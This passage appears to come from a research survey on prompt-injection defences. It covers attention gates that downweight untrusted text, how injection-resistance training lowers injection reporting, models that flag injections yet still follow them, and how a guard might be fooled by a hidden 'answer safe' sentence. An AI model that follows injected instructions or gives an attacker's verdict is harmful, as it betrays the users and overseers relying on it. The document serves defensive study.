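Most of the learned gates move attention away from untrusted text, but a minority do the opposite. Shilov and colleagues measured the direction for each head as

$$\Delta = \log \sigma(g_{TT}) - \log \sigma(g_{TU})$$

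where $g_{TT}$ controls attention from a trusted token to trusted text and $g_{TU}$ controls attention from a trusted token to untrusted text. In the worked example, $\Delta$ is about 2.3. A negative value means that training has turned the head toward untrusted text.

The researchers suspected that these heads help the model notice injections. To test this, they used a task from *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026), in which an assistant summarises emails and has to warn the user about suspicious content. Some of the emails contain an instruction to send a message. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B with all its gates active, with none active, and with only one of the two groups active. Heads without an active gate attended as they had before training.

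| Active gates | Sent the attacker's message | Reported the injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86% | 11.03% |
| Only those that move attention away from untrusted text | 0.31% | 3.60% |
| Only those that move attention toward untrusted text | 0.32% | 28.20% |
| All | 0.37% | 3.11% |

Compared with having no gates, the model reported injections about two and a half times as often with only the second group active, and less than a third as often with all gates active. The full defence therefore makes the model worse at recognising injections, or at least at reporting them, even though some of its gates can have the opposite effect.

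The result is less informative about resistance because even the undefended model sent the message in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, which left little room for improvement. Nobody has tested whether a model with only the second group of gates would withstand the adaptive attackers described above. Shilov and colleagues measured reports only on emails that contained an injection, so part of the gain could come from the model becoming more likely to flag any email. Even with the gain, the model reported only 28.20 per cent of the injections.

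#### What the training rewards

The loss likely comes from the preference training. In the *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) recipe, the preferred answer is the original model's response to the same text without the injection. That answer cannot mention the injected instruction, so training rewards the model for responding as if the instruction were not there. Shilov and colleagues trained their gates on data derived from the same source. They did not try preferred answers that follow the user and also warn about the injection, which would test this explanation.

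The problem also appears without gates, as we would expect if the training target is responsible. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's original experiment, which used about 4,300 injections written by people, Llama-3.3-70B reported 89.8 per cent and its SecAlign version only 54.6 per cent. Neither model sent the attacker's message in any of these cases. Reporting fell in both Llama and GPT-OSS after training to resist injections, although their rates are not comparable because the models and test conditions differ.

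The role probes described earlier identified tool outputs as tool outputs more reliably in the gated GPT-OSS-20B than in the undefended one. The gated model thus seems to represent where text comes from better, while reporting the instructions in that text less often.

#### Recognition without resistance, and both together

A model can also recognise an injection and follow it anyway. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models the same web pages in two tests. In one, the model judged whether the page contained an injection, as a guard would, and in the other it carried out a user's task on the page. In 74.15 per cent of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that injection in the detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74 per cent of pages, compared with 1.97 per cent for GPT-5.5. The models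 could often detect an injection, but they did not use that ability, or did not act on what they detected, while working on another task.

Other results show that the two abilities can coexist. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replays 43 attacks found on GitHub against five models, with one response per attack. Four of the models never carried out an injected instruction. Anthropic's Sonnet model completed the legitimate task and pointed out the injection in 24 of the 43 runs, and its smaller Haiku model did so in 12. The conflict in *Heads of Security* therefore seems to come from how the gates were trained rather than from something inherent to language models.

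### What a source-aware guard would need

An assistant can ignore a hidden sentence in an email and still summarize the email well, but for a guard that sentence is the most important evidence. If the sentence tells the guard to answer "safe", a guard with gates trained like those of Shilov and colleagues might disregard the instruction but still answer "safe", because it has barely read the part that makes the email unsafe.

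The guard therefore has to let untrusted text influence its verdict, and no setting of the gates can remove the risk that comes with this. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split what a head writes at a position $c$ into two sums:

$$\sum_{j \in T} a_{cj}\, x_j\, W_{V} \;+\; \sum_{j \in U} a_{cj}\, x_j\, W_{V}$$

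where $T$ and $U$ are the trusted and untrusted positions and $W_V$ is the part of the output side that acts on each position's vector. Whenever the attention to $U$ is above zero, untrusted text enters the computation that leads to the decision. Heads of Security can make the second sum small but not zero, because its gates never close completely.

Pant and colleagues do not ask for the second sum to vanish, since a model has to respond to what it reads. They ask that two texts with the same meaning lead to the same decision:

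$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; Y(s, u) = Y(s, u')$$

Here $s$ is the trusted instruction, $u$ and $u'$ are untrusted texts, and $Y$ is the decision. This property is a good standard for a guard. If "same meaning" covers close synonyms, a guard that meets the standard must give the product safety email the same verdict whether the email says "safe" or "secure". Pant and colleagues prove that no mechanism within a shared network of this kind can guarantee the property for every text, partly because training can only cover a finite number of variations. The theorem does not establish how often a well-trained guard would fail.

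#### Training that rewards detection

The most important change would be to the training target. The preferred answer should be the correct verdict on the whole text, and the rejected answer should be the verdict the attacker wants. The training examples would also have to include harmless emails that contain ordinary instructions or the guard's label words. Otherwise, the guard could learn to flag every email that contains them.

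Chen and colleagues have trained detectors on similar pairs, though without gates. They matched each attacked web page $x^{+}$ with a copy $x^{-}$ that lacks only the injection, and minimised

$$\frac{1}{2}\big[\ell(x^{+}, 1) + \ell(x^{-}, 0)\big] + \lambda\, \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,m - f(x^{+}) + f(x^{-})}\big)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss $\ell$, which penalises wrong labels. The second term shrinks as the detector's score $f$ for the attacked page rises above its score for the copy, with $m$ as the target difference. The two pages are identical apart from the attack, so the detector cannot separate them by topic or style. A detector with 0.8 billion parameters wrongly flagged 1.35 per cent of harmless pages in HTML form, compared with 20.99 per cent for GPT-5.5, and had a better F1 score.

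With a training target like this, a guard's gates could end up different from an assistant's. More heads might attend to the email, though others might still learn to ignore its instructions. No published experiment has tested this prediction.

#### Labels for quotations and verdicts

The guard's input is easy to label by source, because the software tracks which part is the policy and which is the email. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) trains a guard with markers around the untrusted text, partly to keep it from following instructions there, and has it write an analysis before it names a risk. These markers are part of the text, so the guard has to learn to treat what they enclose differently, whereas gates would build the distinction into the attention calculation.

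The guard's own reasoning is harder to label. Heads of Security treats everything the model writes as trusted. If a reasoning guard quotes the hidden sentence as evidence, the copy is labeled trusted, and later heads can read it through an open gate. A guard would need a separate label for quotations, unless it cites sentences by number.

The position where the guard writes its verdict could also have its own label. The guard could then read the email freely while it reasons, and certain heads could attend less to the email when the guard chooses between "safe" and "unsafe". Those heads could still read these two words in the guard's instructions. With four labels instead of three, a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B would need $80 \times 64 \times 16 = 81{,}920$ gates. This arrangement suits a guard that reasons first, because one that answers immediately may have to gather its evidence from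 the email at the verdict position.

It is also unknown whether such gates would affect copying, because Shilov and colleagues did not run the standard tests for induction heads or concept induction heads on the gated heads. The heads that attend less to untrusted text might copy words, carry tasks or do something else. To stop a guard from copying "safe" out of an email, a developer would have to identify the guard's copying heads and check whether training had lowered their gates.

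Labels by source would not help with an email that misleads the guard without giving it an instruction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of a small injection detector from Meta on ordinary business emails, half of which claimed an authority that the user had not granted. The detectors separated the two halves with an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.59, close to guessing. To recognise such a claim as false, the guard would need to know what the user had authorised, however carefully it read the email.
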